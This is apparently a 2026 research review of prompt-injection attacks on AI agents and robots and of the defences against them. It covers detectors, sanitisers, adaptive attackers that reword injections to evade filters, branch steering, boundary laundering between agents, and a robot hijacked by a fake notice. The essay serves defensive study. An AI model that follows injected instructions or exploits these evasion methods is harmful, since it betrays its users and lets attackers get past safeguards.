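Engineers can state only the entry points with confidence, and only for a specific system. One engineer can list them from the design, and another can check the list against the software and wiring. The total still depends on where they draw the boundaries, so it is a poor basis for comparing robots.

The exposure studies support minimum figures. Thousands of public pages contain injections, and thousands of MCP servers were open to strangers when Zhou and colleagues contacted them. No comparable evidence supports a total or an estimate of how many agents are at risk.

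Accumulated risk is the least certain of the three, although its formula is the most exact. To use the formula, operators would need to know the success rate, the number of attempts and how correlated the attempts are for their own agent. Benchmarks measure only the success rate, and only on attacks that the researchers chose. The formula is still a good reason not to treat a 0.5% success rate as safe, particularly for an agent that strangers can contact as often as they like.

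## How well do trained models and input filters resist?

An agent's accumulated risk depends partly on how often a single attack succeeds. Developers can try to lower that rate by marking outside text as untrusted, training the model to ignore instructions in it, scanning it with a separate detector, or deleting suspicious passages before the model receives them. These measures do not change what the agent is allowed to do, so an attack that gets past them can cause as much damage as before.

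### Marking text and training the model

The simplest way to mark outside text, such as a web page or email, is to put delimiters around it and tell the model that everything between them is data. Spotlighting, a method from 2024, can also alter the text, for example by putting a special character between words, so that the mark runs through the whole passage. Developers can also repeat the user's request after the outside text. These methods need no access to the model's weights, and a developer can add them in an afternoon.

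Models often judge a passage's role by its style, so a mark helps only if the model gives it more weight than the wording of the text. Developers therefore train models to give the mark more weight. One approach, the instruction hierarchy, teaches a model to follow the higher-priority message when two conflict. Another, SecAlign, trains a model on prompts that contain an injected instruction, each paired with two possible replies. The training makes the reply that answers the user more likely and the reply that obeys the injection less likely. In adversarial training, developers add attacks that succeeded against an earlier version of the model to the training data and train again.

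A method called ASIDE gives a word one vector when it is part of an instruction and a different vector when it is part of the data. This removes the overlap between instructions and data that Pant and colleagues showed is certain to occur for single tokens in ordinary models, though the two could still become mixed in deeper layers. All training-based methods require access to the weights, so a company that rents a closed model has to rely on the provider.

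### Separate detectors

A detector is a classifier that scores each piece of incoming text and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. It needs good training examples to distinguish attacks from the many legitimate instructions on web pages, such as button labels and help text. If the hostile examples come from different kinds of site than the clean ones, the detector may learn to recognise the sites rather than the attacks.

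Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, addressed this with 38,675 pairs of pages. The two pages in a pair are the same except that one contains an injection. Most of the injections came from pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. The researchers, several of whom work at the AI search company Perplexity, used the pairs to train a small detector called BrowseSafe-Guard. Besides the usual penalty for wrong answers, its training includes the term

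Softplus(m − f(x⁺) + f(x⁻))

where f is the detector's score, x⁺ the attacked page, x⁻ its clean copy and m a margin. Softplus is a smooth function that is close to zero for large negative inputs, so the penalty fades once the attacked page scores well above its copy.

The table compares how well BrowseSafe-Guard and general models prompted to detect injections performed on the pages' HTML. The share of hostile pages caught is calculated from the published accuracy and false-alarm rate, given that half of the test pages were hostile.

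| Detector | Hostile pages caught | Clean pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.0% | 1.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.5% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.6% | 21.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1% | 4.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.8% | 66.9% |

Haiku's high catch rate means little because it also flagged two thirds of the clean pages. BrowseSafe-Guard had an advantage because it was trained on pages from the same collection. It did worse on other versions of the same pages, wrongly flagging 7.4% of the clean pages when they were in Markdown, a simplified text format.

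A model can detect an injection and still follow it. Chen and colleagues also gave the models ordinary tasks on the attacked pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged the page when asked only to look for attacks. Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.7% of pages, compared with 2.0% for GPT-5.5. This is a good reason to run detection as a separate step, even with the same model.

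### Deleting instructions with CommandSans

A detector that blocks a whole email because of one sentence also blocks the information the user wanted, whereas a sanitiser removes only the suspicious part. *CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) describes a sanitiser that deletes anything addressed to an AI system, on the principle that data should not contain executable instructions. It doesn't try to judge whether an instruction is malicious.

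Suppose an email contains an invoice, a request to pay by Friday and a sentence telling the reader's AI assistant to forward some bank statements. CommandSans processes it in three steps:

1. The agent's mail tool returns the email, and the surrounding software passes the text to CommandSans before the agent's model receives it.
2. A small language model labels each token as part of an instruction to an AI or not. The request to pay by Friday is addressed to a person, so its tokens should get the second label. The sentence about the bank statements should get the first.
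3. The software deletes the tokens labelled as instructions and gives the rest to the agent, which carries on with its task.

The labelling model has 279 million parameters and can only classify tokens. Because it can't follow instructions, it is harder to hijack than a chat model doing the same job. Das and colleagues trained the basic version on 4,000 examples from public datasets of instructions and tool use, labelled by GPT-4. None of the examples was an attack. When they checked samples of 100 by hand, they found fewer than 5% of the labels wrong on average. For a second version, CommandSans*, they added 5,431 synthetic tool results containing injections, as well as text with random characters inserted.

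CommandSans* is trained to find all instructions to an AI, not only malicious ones. On AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, it reduced the success rate of a fixed attack from 34.7% to 3.5% for GPT-4o and from 16.0% to 0.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A comparable model trained to find malicious injections reduced the GPT-4o rate only to 21.9%. A detector that blocked the agent reduced it to zero, but GPT-4o then completed 7% of its ordinary tasks, down from 69%, compared with 77% when it used CommandSans*.

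Das and colleagues also invited experts to attack an email agent. The experts had the source code and could see which passages the sanitiser deleted. Their attacks succeeded 34.4% of the time without a defence and 2.8% with CommandSans. A retrained version, CommandSans*, reduced the rate to 1.7%, but nobody designed new attacks against it. The researchers acknowledge that hostile text without an explicit instruction remains a weakness. In the example above, the sanitiser would not remove a fraudulent invoice. In a test with program code, it deleted the hostile instructions but left the hostile code, and the attack success rate barely changed.

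The principle also has exceptions. Some software projects include files with instructions for coding agents on how to build and test the code. A sanitiser of this kind would delete those instructions unless the developer exempted the files. Anyone who can edit an exempt file can then give the agent instructions.

### Attackers who revise their text

Dorzhiev's firewall for robots stopped every attack it was set up to detect but missed two reworded versions, and larger studies of software agents have found the same problem. Chen and colleagues tested seven models on 1,024 tasks from their collection. They first tried the injection from the original page. If it failed, other models used the agent's behaviour to revise the text, for up to 64 attempts in total.

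| Model | Original injection | Within 64 attempts | Goal: change an application's state | Goal: change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% | 40.57% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% | 81.43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 59.45% | 86.00% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% | 96.86% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% | 82.13% | 98.00% |
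| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% | 90.03% | 96.86% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% | 97.00% |

The last two columns divide the 64-attempt results by the attacker's goal. Some attacks only had to alter the agent's answer to the user, while others had to change an application's state, for example by altering a file or sending a message. State changes usually do more harm, and the two strongest models resisted them much better. Roughly 70% of the goals concerned only the answer, so the overall rates mostly reflect altered answers.

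The original injections were almost useless for ranking the models. Kimi K2 and Haiku 4.5 started with the same attack success rate but ended 17 percentage points apart, and GPT-5.5 started with the lowest rate but ended with more than twice Sonnet 5's. Sonnet 5's starting rate of 2.05% is not directly comparable with the earlier figure of 19.7% for pages on which it flagged and followed an injection. For the 2.05%, a verifier had to confirm that the attack had met a fixed goal, whereas for the 19.7%, a model judged whether the response followed the injection.

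Some of the increase must come from having 64 attempts instead of one. If each attempt against GPT-5.5 had an independent 0.49% chance of success, the attacker would succeed on 27% of tasks through repetition alone. The attacker actually succeeded on 65%, so revising the text made a large difference. For Sonnet 5, the same calculation gives 73%, far more than the 31% observed. Sonnet 5 seems to have resisted whatever the attacker tried on many tasks, so extra attempts added little.

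These attackers had an unusually detailed view of the agent's behaviour. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, gave theirs much less. It learned only how many times its text had succeeded, had six rounds of revision, and had to write one text that would work across different user requests. It didn't know which of ten defences was in place. Even so, with an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, it got past filters that had looked strong:

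| Filter | Fixed attack | Revised attack |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |

The revised attack succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence, so all three filters still helped. But PIGuard and ProtectAI reduced the agent's success on ordinary tasks by a quarter to a half on every model. DataFilter let the most attacks through. It is the closest of the three to CommandSans because it removes injected text.

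Results also depend on the agent's underlying model. PIGuard let through only 4.6% of revised attacks when the agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash. The fixed attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 just 0.3% of the time with no defence, so almost any filter tested on that model with that attack would appear excellent.

Ma and colleagues found that filters do worst when the user lets outside text determine what the agent does. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, revised attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the user specified the whole task, such as changing an address to a particular street and number, and in 54.2% when the user gave an open-ended request, such as completing every item on an online to-do list. A hostile item on such a list can look just like the others, and the user has asked the agent to act on all of them. Defences that restrict the agent's actions, including Progent and CaMeL, did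 not depend on spotting the hostile item and generally held up better.

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (November 2026) reported even worse figures in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*. Their test used pop-ups with ordinary wording whose buttons led to a hostile page or download. Revised attacks succeeded about 92% of the time, averaged over ten defences for agents that work from screenshots and eleven for agents that also receive a list of page elements. But the agents ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, and with no defence the unrevised attacks already succeeded 89 to 92% of the time. Most of the defences had therefore failed before the attacker revised anything.

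A detector called SnapGuard held the fixed attack to a 15.9% success rate on the agents with page elements, but the revised attack reached 80.6%. DeAction, which checks whether each action fits the user's task, held the revised attack to 74.1% on the same agents. It also raised an alarm in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages.

Zhang and colleagues then retrained another detector on their own attack pages. The attack's success rate against it fell from about 90% to zero. But the detector also flagged 39 to 77% of harmless pop-ups, depending on the type of agent, up from 1% before retraining. It seems to have learned to flag pop-ups in general. The test also used a fixed attack, so it doesn't show how well the retrained detector would resist an attacker who adapted to it.

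### Scores for the newest models

AI companies publish much lower figures for their recent models. Adaptive injections in coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8, according to a summary of Fable 5's system card by the digital agency Digital Applied (2026). Anthropic also sells Fable's underlying model under the name Mythos, with fewer restrictions, mainly in biology and cybersecurity, as Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an external injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. In September, it called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model on an external benchmark of indirect injection.

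OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). It therefore failed nearly 300 times as often against indirect injections, which matter most to an agent reading outside data. The evidence on Google's Gemini 4 comes from PromptArmor, a security vendor that describes its *FrontierBreach* as the only known benchmark with successful attacks on the Gemini 4 Carbon model. If that is right, the model resists most public tests but isn't immune, though PromptArmor has an interest in making the claim.

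Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 have since succeeded the Anthropic and OpenAI models behind these percentages. None of the figures is directly comparable with the BrowseSafe++ results, which cover different models and web tasks. Success rates also depend on whether they count single attempts or repeated attempts on the same task. BrowseSafe++ counts a task as lost if any of 64 attempts succeeds. Anthropic's coding test made 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the share of single attempts that succeeded, the chance of at least one success in 200 independent attempts would be 56%. The chance would be lower if the attempts were correlated.

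Company tests can also be demanding because they involve people, who may bring ingenuity that an automated search lacks. Anthropic, for example, uses outside red-teamers and a live bug bounty, which pays people for finding successful attacks. The newest models are probably harder to hijack than those of a year ago, but the published percentages don't measure how much harder when the agent has different tools and faces a different attacker.

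### Raising the attacker's costs

Defences that eventually fail can still make attacks slower and more expensive. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) measured how long several defences lasted against an automated attacker that made ten attempts per round to extract secrets from a chatbot. An input filter held for 39 rounds (about 390 attempts) before a serious leak, delimiters for 84 rounds, and a prompt setting out an instruction hierarchy for 247 rounds (about 2,470 attempts).

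The chatbot in those attacks ran with its built-in safety filters off, and some of the researchers work for a company that sells testing tools. The attacks were also direct, so the attacker read every reply. Someone who plants text on a web page gets less feedback and would probably need longer. Each failed attempt also gives the operator a chance to notice and block the sender. An attacker can avoid that risk by practising on a private copy of the agent, if one is available. In the pop-up study, pages tuned against one model succeeded on two others in 84 to 95% of runs without further changes.

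Filters also help against attackers who copy existing injections. Most injections in the web crawl by Khodayari and colleagues came from a few dozen templates, which a detector can learn easily. Filters help weaker models more than strong ones, where the gain is modest because they already ignore most copied attacks. In BrowseSafe++, attack success rates for strong models were low even before filtering.

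BrowseSafe-Guard costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages on a rented graphics processor, compared with $19 to $181 for a frontier model used as the detector. Neither requires changing the agent's own model or tools.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

The larger cost comes from false alarms. Let π be the share of pages that are hostile, r the share of hostile pages a detector catches and f the share of clean pages it flags. The share of its alarms that are genuine is then

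rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

BrowseSafe-Guard has r = 97.95% and f = 1.35% on HTML. The table shows what would happen if it scanned a million pages. The top row assumes about eight affected pages per million, the rate Khodayari and colleagues found in their web crawl.

| Hostile pages | Attacks caught | False alarms | Genuine alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 in a million | 8 | 13,500 | 0.06% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 980 | 13,487 | 6.8% |
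| 1 in 100 | 9,795 | 13,365 | 42% |
| 1 in 2, as in the benchmark | 489,750 | 6,750 | 98.6% |

The detector is equally accurate in every row. At the rate found in the crawl, only about one alarm in 1,700 would be genuine, and a person checking them all would soon stop paying attention. For half of the alarms to be genuine, the detector would have to flag no more than about eight of every million clean pages.

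The false-alarm rate on ordinary pages may be lower than 1.35%, because the benchmark's clean pages are copies of pages that contained injections. An inbox under deliberate attack would also have a higher share of hostile items than the web as a whole. But the way BrowseSafe++ was collected suggests that false alarms are a real problem. The browser agent's own classifier had flagged about 603,000 pages. Chen and colleagues added others that matched suspicious phrases, removed duplicates, and had three models vote on whether each remaining page contained a working injection. Only 58,036 passed. Even if the classifier had flagged all of those, roughly nine in ten of the pages it flagged would have failed the vote or been duplicates. The classifier may have been set to flag anything doubtful, which would suit collecting examples better than daily use.

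The effect of a false alarm depends on what the software does next. If an agent reads 200 clean pages a day, a detector that has a false-alarm rate of 1.35% and stops the agent at each alarm would interrupt the user nearly three times a day. A sanitiser with the same rate would delete a harmless passage from each flagged page and let the agent continue, but the user might never learn that something was missing.

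## Can an agent be built so that untrusted data cannot choose its actions?

Filters and training make an agent less likely to follow instructions in hostile text, but the model that chooses its actions still processes that text. Developers can instead split the agent so that this model never receives outside data. An injected instruction then cannot directly add an action, however persuasive its wording.

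### Two models with separate jobs

Willison proposed this design, the dual-LLM or two-model pattern, in 2023. A privileged model receives the user's request and chooses which tools to call. A quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted data. It has no tools and only returns values, such as a date or a summary, which ordinary software stores in variables. The privileged model can plan to send the summary to Jane without receiving the summary's text.

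If such an agent opens a web page that contains an instruction to delete files, only the quarantined model reads the instruction, and that model cannot delete anything. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyzes the pattern formally and concludes that an injection cannot add a tool call to the plan. An injection can still change a value, though, so an attacker may be able to change the account number in a payment that the user requested.

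### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), adds protection for the values. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, illustrate it with an agent that has to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send Bob a note about a meeting. The privileged model's plan is a short program, which looks roughly like this:

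```
messages = read_channel("general")
address = extract("Bob's email address", messages)
send_message(address, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

CaMeL handles the task in five steps:

1. The privileged model writes the program in a restricted form of Python, before the agent reads any messages.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the first line. It stores the messages and labels them with their source and with who may read them.
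3. The interpreter gives the messages to the quarantined model, which has to return an email address.
4. The interpreter labels the address. A value inherits the labels of the data it came from, so the address is untrusted because the messages were.
5. Before sending the note, the interpreter runs a policy. This is a small function that examines the tool, its arguments and their labels, and either allows or denies the call.

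Suppose an attacker has posted a false address for Bob in the channel. The attack leaves the program as the user wanted it, but without a policy the note goes to the attacker. A policy that accepts only recipients from trusted sources blocks the note at step 5.

The same policy would block Bob's real address if it came from the channel, because both addresses would carry the same label. The user would then have to confirm the address, or the agent would have to look it up in a trusted address book.

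This use of labels is called information-flow control. As Kim and colleagues explain, integrity protection stops untrusted data from influencing tool calls, while confidentiality protection stops private data from reaching untrusted recipients. CaMeL's source labels support integrity, and its reader labels support confidentiality. Even with both protections, a poisoned document can still lead the agent to give the user a misleading summary.

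CaMeLoT adds a check before the program runs. It converts the program into a finite set of states and checks every possible path for rule violations. In Bob's case, it finds the untrusted recipient without calling any tool and sends the failing path back to the privileged model, which can revise the program. The system has not yet read any outside data, so an attacker cannot influence the revision. CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about a whole plan, such as requiring approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. It reproduced 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies for one benchmark. The other six depend on facts known only at run time, such as who can currently open a file.

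### What the labels cost and what they miss

CaMeL's published results are for the AgentDojo benchmark. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injection within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

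Later reruns found a much higher cost when the policies were switched on. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with and without its policies. *Trident* (2026) compares CaMeL with an undefended agent on all four groups of tasks. These are the completion rates without attacks:

| Tasks | Model | Compared with | Rate | CaMeL with policies |
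|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | GPT-5.2 | CaMeL without policies | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| Banking | MiMo-v2.5 | CaMeL without policies | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| All four groups | GPT-4.1 | Undefended agent | 82.5% | 42.3% |
| All four groups | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Undefended agent | 86.6% | 46.4% |

The original figures came from a different model, OpenAI's o3, which may explain part of the gap. The banking results are also imprecise, because they cover only 16 tasks with three runs each. But both reruns suggest that strict policies can stop an agent from finishing about half the tasks it could otherwise do.

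With its policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the banking runs that finished. A few attacks succeeded with the policies off, including two that the two-model pattern should have made impossible. In those two, the user had asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file, and the privileged model wrote a program that could call whichever tool the file named, so the file's contents could determine the agent's actions even though the two models were still separate.

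Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's label tracking. Suppose a program sets a variable called "rich" to true, then changes it to false if a private bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the change and the variable keeps its original public label, so a later step can send it to an outsider even though it now reveals that the balance is high. CaMeL's retry mechanism also leaks, because whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of private data, and repeated attempts can reveal more. An outsider cannot write the program, so these flaws alone do not give an outsider an attack, but they show that CaMeL's guarantee is weaker than its design suggests.

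Their own agent, Randori, runs on an interpreter with machine-checked proofs about how labels spread. Randori first practises its plan in an artificial copy of the environment, so it can correct mistakes without reading outside data. The plan can also specify in advance that particular untrusted values may be used. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks, and across three models it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had rewritten the file. Randori could have blocked either attack only by refusing to act on the file.

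### Progent's privilege rules

In Progent, another 2025 system, the same model reads outside data and chooses actions, but a separate program checks each tool call against rules about the tool and its arguments. If a user asks to pay Anna $40, for example, a rule could allow the payment tool to send money only to Anna's account and only up to $40. A language model writes the rules from the user's request and can update them as tool results arrive.

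Hostile text cannot make the checking program ignore its rules, and developers can add Progent to an existing agent without rebuilding it. However, the rules check an argument's value, not its origin, so they would not stop a false account number that satisfied them.

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent on three groups of AgentDojo tasks. Their adaptive attack presented the hostile action as a necessary, pre-authorised step, so that the rule-writing model would allow it. The first four rows show attack success rates:

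| | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, probably because its milder wording was less likely to persuade the agent, so the result is weak evidence that Progent resists a determined attacker. The test used one small model with 7 billion parameters, eight user tasks per group and one attack template. Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which is building security tools of this kind.

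*Trident* reports a less favourable result on harder tasks, with attacks that include requests to loosen the rules. When the user approved every rule update, attacks on Progent succeeded in 7.0 to 41.8% of runs, depending on the model. When a simulated user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action, attacks still succeeded in 5.8 to 11.9% of runs. In these cases the checking program works as intended, but it enforces rules that hostile text has already influenced.

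### Tasks that depend on what the agent finds

A planner that receives no observations cannot adapt its plan to what happens. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent whose call to an online service fails because the service has changed. The agent needs to read the new documentation and adjust its plan, but under strict isolation it may repeat the same failing call indefinitely. Debugging raises a similar problem, because each attempted fix can produce a new error.

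*Trident* includes a benchmark of 45 such tasks, called ReplanInject. In one, the user's manager forwards a caterer's email with an invoice and some requests, and the user asks the agent to take care of them. Nobody can write the full plan before reading the email. Even without attacks, CaMeL completed only 7.4% of ReplanInject tasks with GPT-4.1 and 8.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This weakness mostly doesn't show up on AgentDojo, because only 20 of its 97 tasks depend on outside data in this way.

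Better planning alone would not fix most of CaMeL's failures with GPT-4.1. Of its 1,215 runs, 574 ended when a policy blocked a harmless action because the action depended on untrusted data. In another 377, the quarantined model failed to extract what the plan needed.

### Plans that contain branches

One answer is to write the alternatives into the plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to computer-use agents, which operate the mouse and keyboard and normally look at a screenshot before every action.

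In Foerster and colleagues' design, the privileged model writes a complete plan in advance, with a repeated cycle of observing, verifying and acting. In each cycle, a quarantined vision model describes the screen. Another quarantined model checks the description against a condition in the plan, such as whether a cookie banner is visible, and returns yes or no. The interpreter then selects the matching branch, which the privileged model has already written.

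The plans averaged 213 lines of code and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. A typical run uses only about half of the plan's steps. The agent needed 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended one.

It also solved fewer tasks. The paper reports that the agent kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance. This figure comes from 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without isolation, and counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. With one attempt, the agent solved 28.4% of them. The small model UI-TARS, also given one attempt, solved 51 of 339 automatically graded tasks with isolation and 60 without it. It appeared to improve by 19% only because the isolated version had three attempts.

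An attacker can still influence which branch of its plan the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one demonstration, an advertisement imitated a cookie banner. The plan already included a routine for closing such banners, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's website. In another, small pixel changes in an advertisement made the vision model return the wrong place to click.

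Neither of the two defences tested was reliable. Comparing the screenshot with the page's code stopped some fake banners but not those whose code also imitated a cookie banner. Asking a second vision model to confirm each click raised token use to 6.57 times that of an undefended agent, and the pixel attack still worked. CaMeL's policies would be hard to apply here, because a click at given coordinates could do anything from closing a window to sending money.

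### Letting the planner learn a little

*Trident* describes a planner that can revise its plan after asking a quarantined model questions about outside data, each with a fixed set of possible answers. A yes-or-no answer counts as one bit, and a choice among k categories counts as log₂ k bits. In the catering example, the planner can ask whether the email contains an invoice (1 bit) and which of three known suppliers sent it (about 1.58 bits). The planner never receives the amount, which the policy caps. The account number comes from the company's own records, so a line in the email about new bank details cannot redirect the payment.

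Learning whether an action succeeded or failed can also give an attacker some influence, so it is charged to a separate budget. If the budget for answers is β bits and the one for these outcomes is σ, an attacker can choose among at most

2^(β + σ)

different sequences of visible actions, with the user's choices and the models' randomness held fixed. If both budgets are zero, there is only one sequence.

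With larger budgets, the limit is very loose. Median use was 19 to 26 bits for answers and 5 to 10 bits for outcomes. Even 24 bits in total would allow nearly 17 million sequences. The budgets never ran out in the main tests, so the results depend on the hidden values, the policies and the user's approval of doubtful actions.

The Trident agent completed 54.2 to 74.2% of ReplanInject tasks under attack, depending on the model. Attacks succeeded in at most 4.8% of runs when the simulated user approved every request, and in none when it rejected every request that showed the attacker's action. With real users, the rate would be in between. Users would have to judge about one request per task. Each run cost $0.10 to $0.24.

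The hardest tasks were those in which outside content determined which actions to take. The agent completed only 22 to 41% of these under attack, and they accounted for most of the successful attacks. An injected request to send the caterer a list of attendees looks much like a genuine one, so the user has to decide.

### A closed door or a person in the way

A robot faces the same problem whenever its surroundings differ from the plan. Suppose a robot has to carry a box to a storeroom. A privileged planner could receive the operator's request and a trusted map, while a separate vision model reports whether each door is open, closed or unclear. If a door is closed, the planner could choose another route without receiving the words on a sign taped to it.

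Writing every route in advance would quickly become impractical, since ten doors, each open or closed, have 1,024 combinations. Ordinary route-finding software could instead use the reported door states to choose a path within an area the operator had approved. False reports could then change the robot's route, but not its destination or task.

A robot needs to respond faster when a person is in the corridor. If the planner received a yes-or-no answer 20 times a second, it would use up a 32-bit budget in 1.6 seconds. The navigation software would therefore have to slow the robot or steer it around the person without consulting the planner. The planner would need to know only whether the way remained blocked.

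Branch steering would still work. An attacker could make an open door look closed, or hold it shut, and send the robot down another corridor. The designer has to make sure every available route is acceptable even if an attacker chooses it. Nagaraja and colleagues also warn that an attacker could cause repeated errors that keep a robot's control server replanning endlessly and use up its paid cloud computing. A limit on replanning would stop this, but the robot would then have to wait for help.

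A VLA does not fit this design, because it has no separate planner to isolate. A developer could put an isolated planner above it to decide the task, but text in the camera's view could still affect how the model carries out each step.

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of CaMeL or another two-model planner on a robot, even in simulation. Related work on robots lets the planner read untrusted data, then checks the actions it chooses. Altaweel and colleagues use a second language model for this check. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) reports that its checks rejected every unauthorised action in a small set of live experiments with language models, but leaves integration with ROS 2 or a simulator to future work. The results from office software are a reason to try isolation on robots, but they don't show whether it would be fast enough or how often the robot would get stuck.

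### When isolated agents talk to each other

Protecting each agent separately does not protect a team. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues demonstrated this in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) with three agents that each ran CaMeL without data policies. A coordinator asked a database agent for information about job applicants, summarised it and told a notification agent to send the summary to Julie on Slack. An attacker had put a request in the database to email the data to an outside address.

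The database agent and the coordinator treated the text as untrusted data, and their plans did not change. But the coordinator included the summary in its written instruction to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole instruction as a trusted request, so its privileged model read the attacker's text and added a step to email the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another.

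Multi-CaMeL splits each call between agents into a message and a set of variables. The message contains instructions and may not depend on any tool's output. The variables carry the data, which the receiving agent's privileged model can refer to but not read. The interpreter enforces this split and passes on each value's labels.

The tests used five models and 949 attacks per model. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with Multi-CaMeL. Every attack that succeeded against CaMeL on each agent used boundary laundering. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5, even without a defence, so the benchmark gives little evidence of how much the newest models would gain. CaMeL's data policies were off in the tests, so Multi-CaMeL's guarantee in this form covers added actions but not false values.

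On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, applying CaMeL to each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures occurred because an agent needed an action that its plan did not include.

*Kaer* (2026) addresses that problem for teams of agents. Its planner accepts feedback from other agents only through abstract templates and repairs the plan with a fixed set of operations, so every revised plan keeps the original plan's security rules. In its tests, Kaer was more secure than two existing systems and completed more tasks on average than ControlValve, the one designed for security.

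Multi-CaMeL works only for teams arranged as a tree, in which each agent takes instructions from a single parent. Robots that warn one another directly or share a memory have no such parent. They would need to separate instructions from data in every message and memory entry, an extension that Peters-Gill and colleagues leave to future work.

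## How can a robot check that an action belongs to its mission?

Isolation keeps hostile text away from the planner, but a robot's planner often has to read about its surroundings. Some designers therefore assume that hostile text will reach the planner, and they check each action it proposes. These checks usually test whether the action is physically safe, so an attacker can get past them by steering the robot towards a safe action that nobody approved.

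### A safe trip to the wrong room

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, September 2026) gives the example of a hospital delivery robot. An operator tells it to carry a package of medicine from Pharmacy Desk A to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30. On the way, its camera picks up a printed notice that Station 101 is closed and all packages go to Station 103. The language model that plans the route treats the notice as a change of orders. The new route involves no collision, speeding or risky handling, so it doesn't trigger a safety monitor, and the robot delivers the medicine to the wrong station.

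Chepuri and Srivastava call this safety-compliant mission hijacking. A plan counts as a hijacking if the robot can carry it out and every action passes the safety check, but at least one action is outside what the operator authorised. The same method could make a robot arm pick up the wrong container, or a service robot film a private office "for verification".

*EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a benchmark for robot agents, draws the same distinction between what a robot can do and what it may do. Many existing checks cover only hazards. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, which checks a user's command for hazards and then authorises it, rejects it or asks for more information. A trip to Station 103 is no more hazardous than a trip to Station 101, so a check of this kind would probably treat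 them the same.

### The signed mission

AuthGuard-R is a program that runs between the planner and the robot's controller. It compares each proposed action with a mission that the operator approved before the robot set off. Software creates the mission by converting the operator's request into a structured record. A language model may suggest the entries, but fixed rules check their format and the operator has to confirm them. If the request doesn't identify the package or the room, the software has to ask the operator.

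The record lists the permitted actions, objects, places and numerical limits. It also contains the robot's identity, an expiry time and any conditions that must hold. The operator signs it with a private key, so changing the destination later invalidates the signature. A one-time number prevents an attacker from reusing a completed mission.

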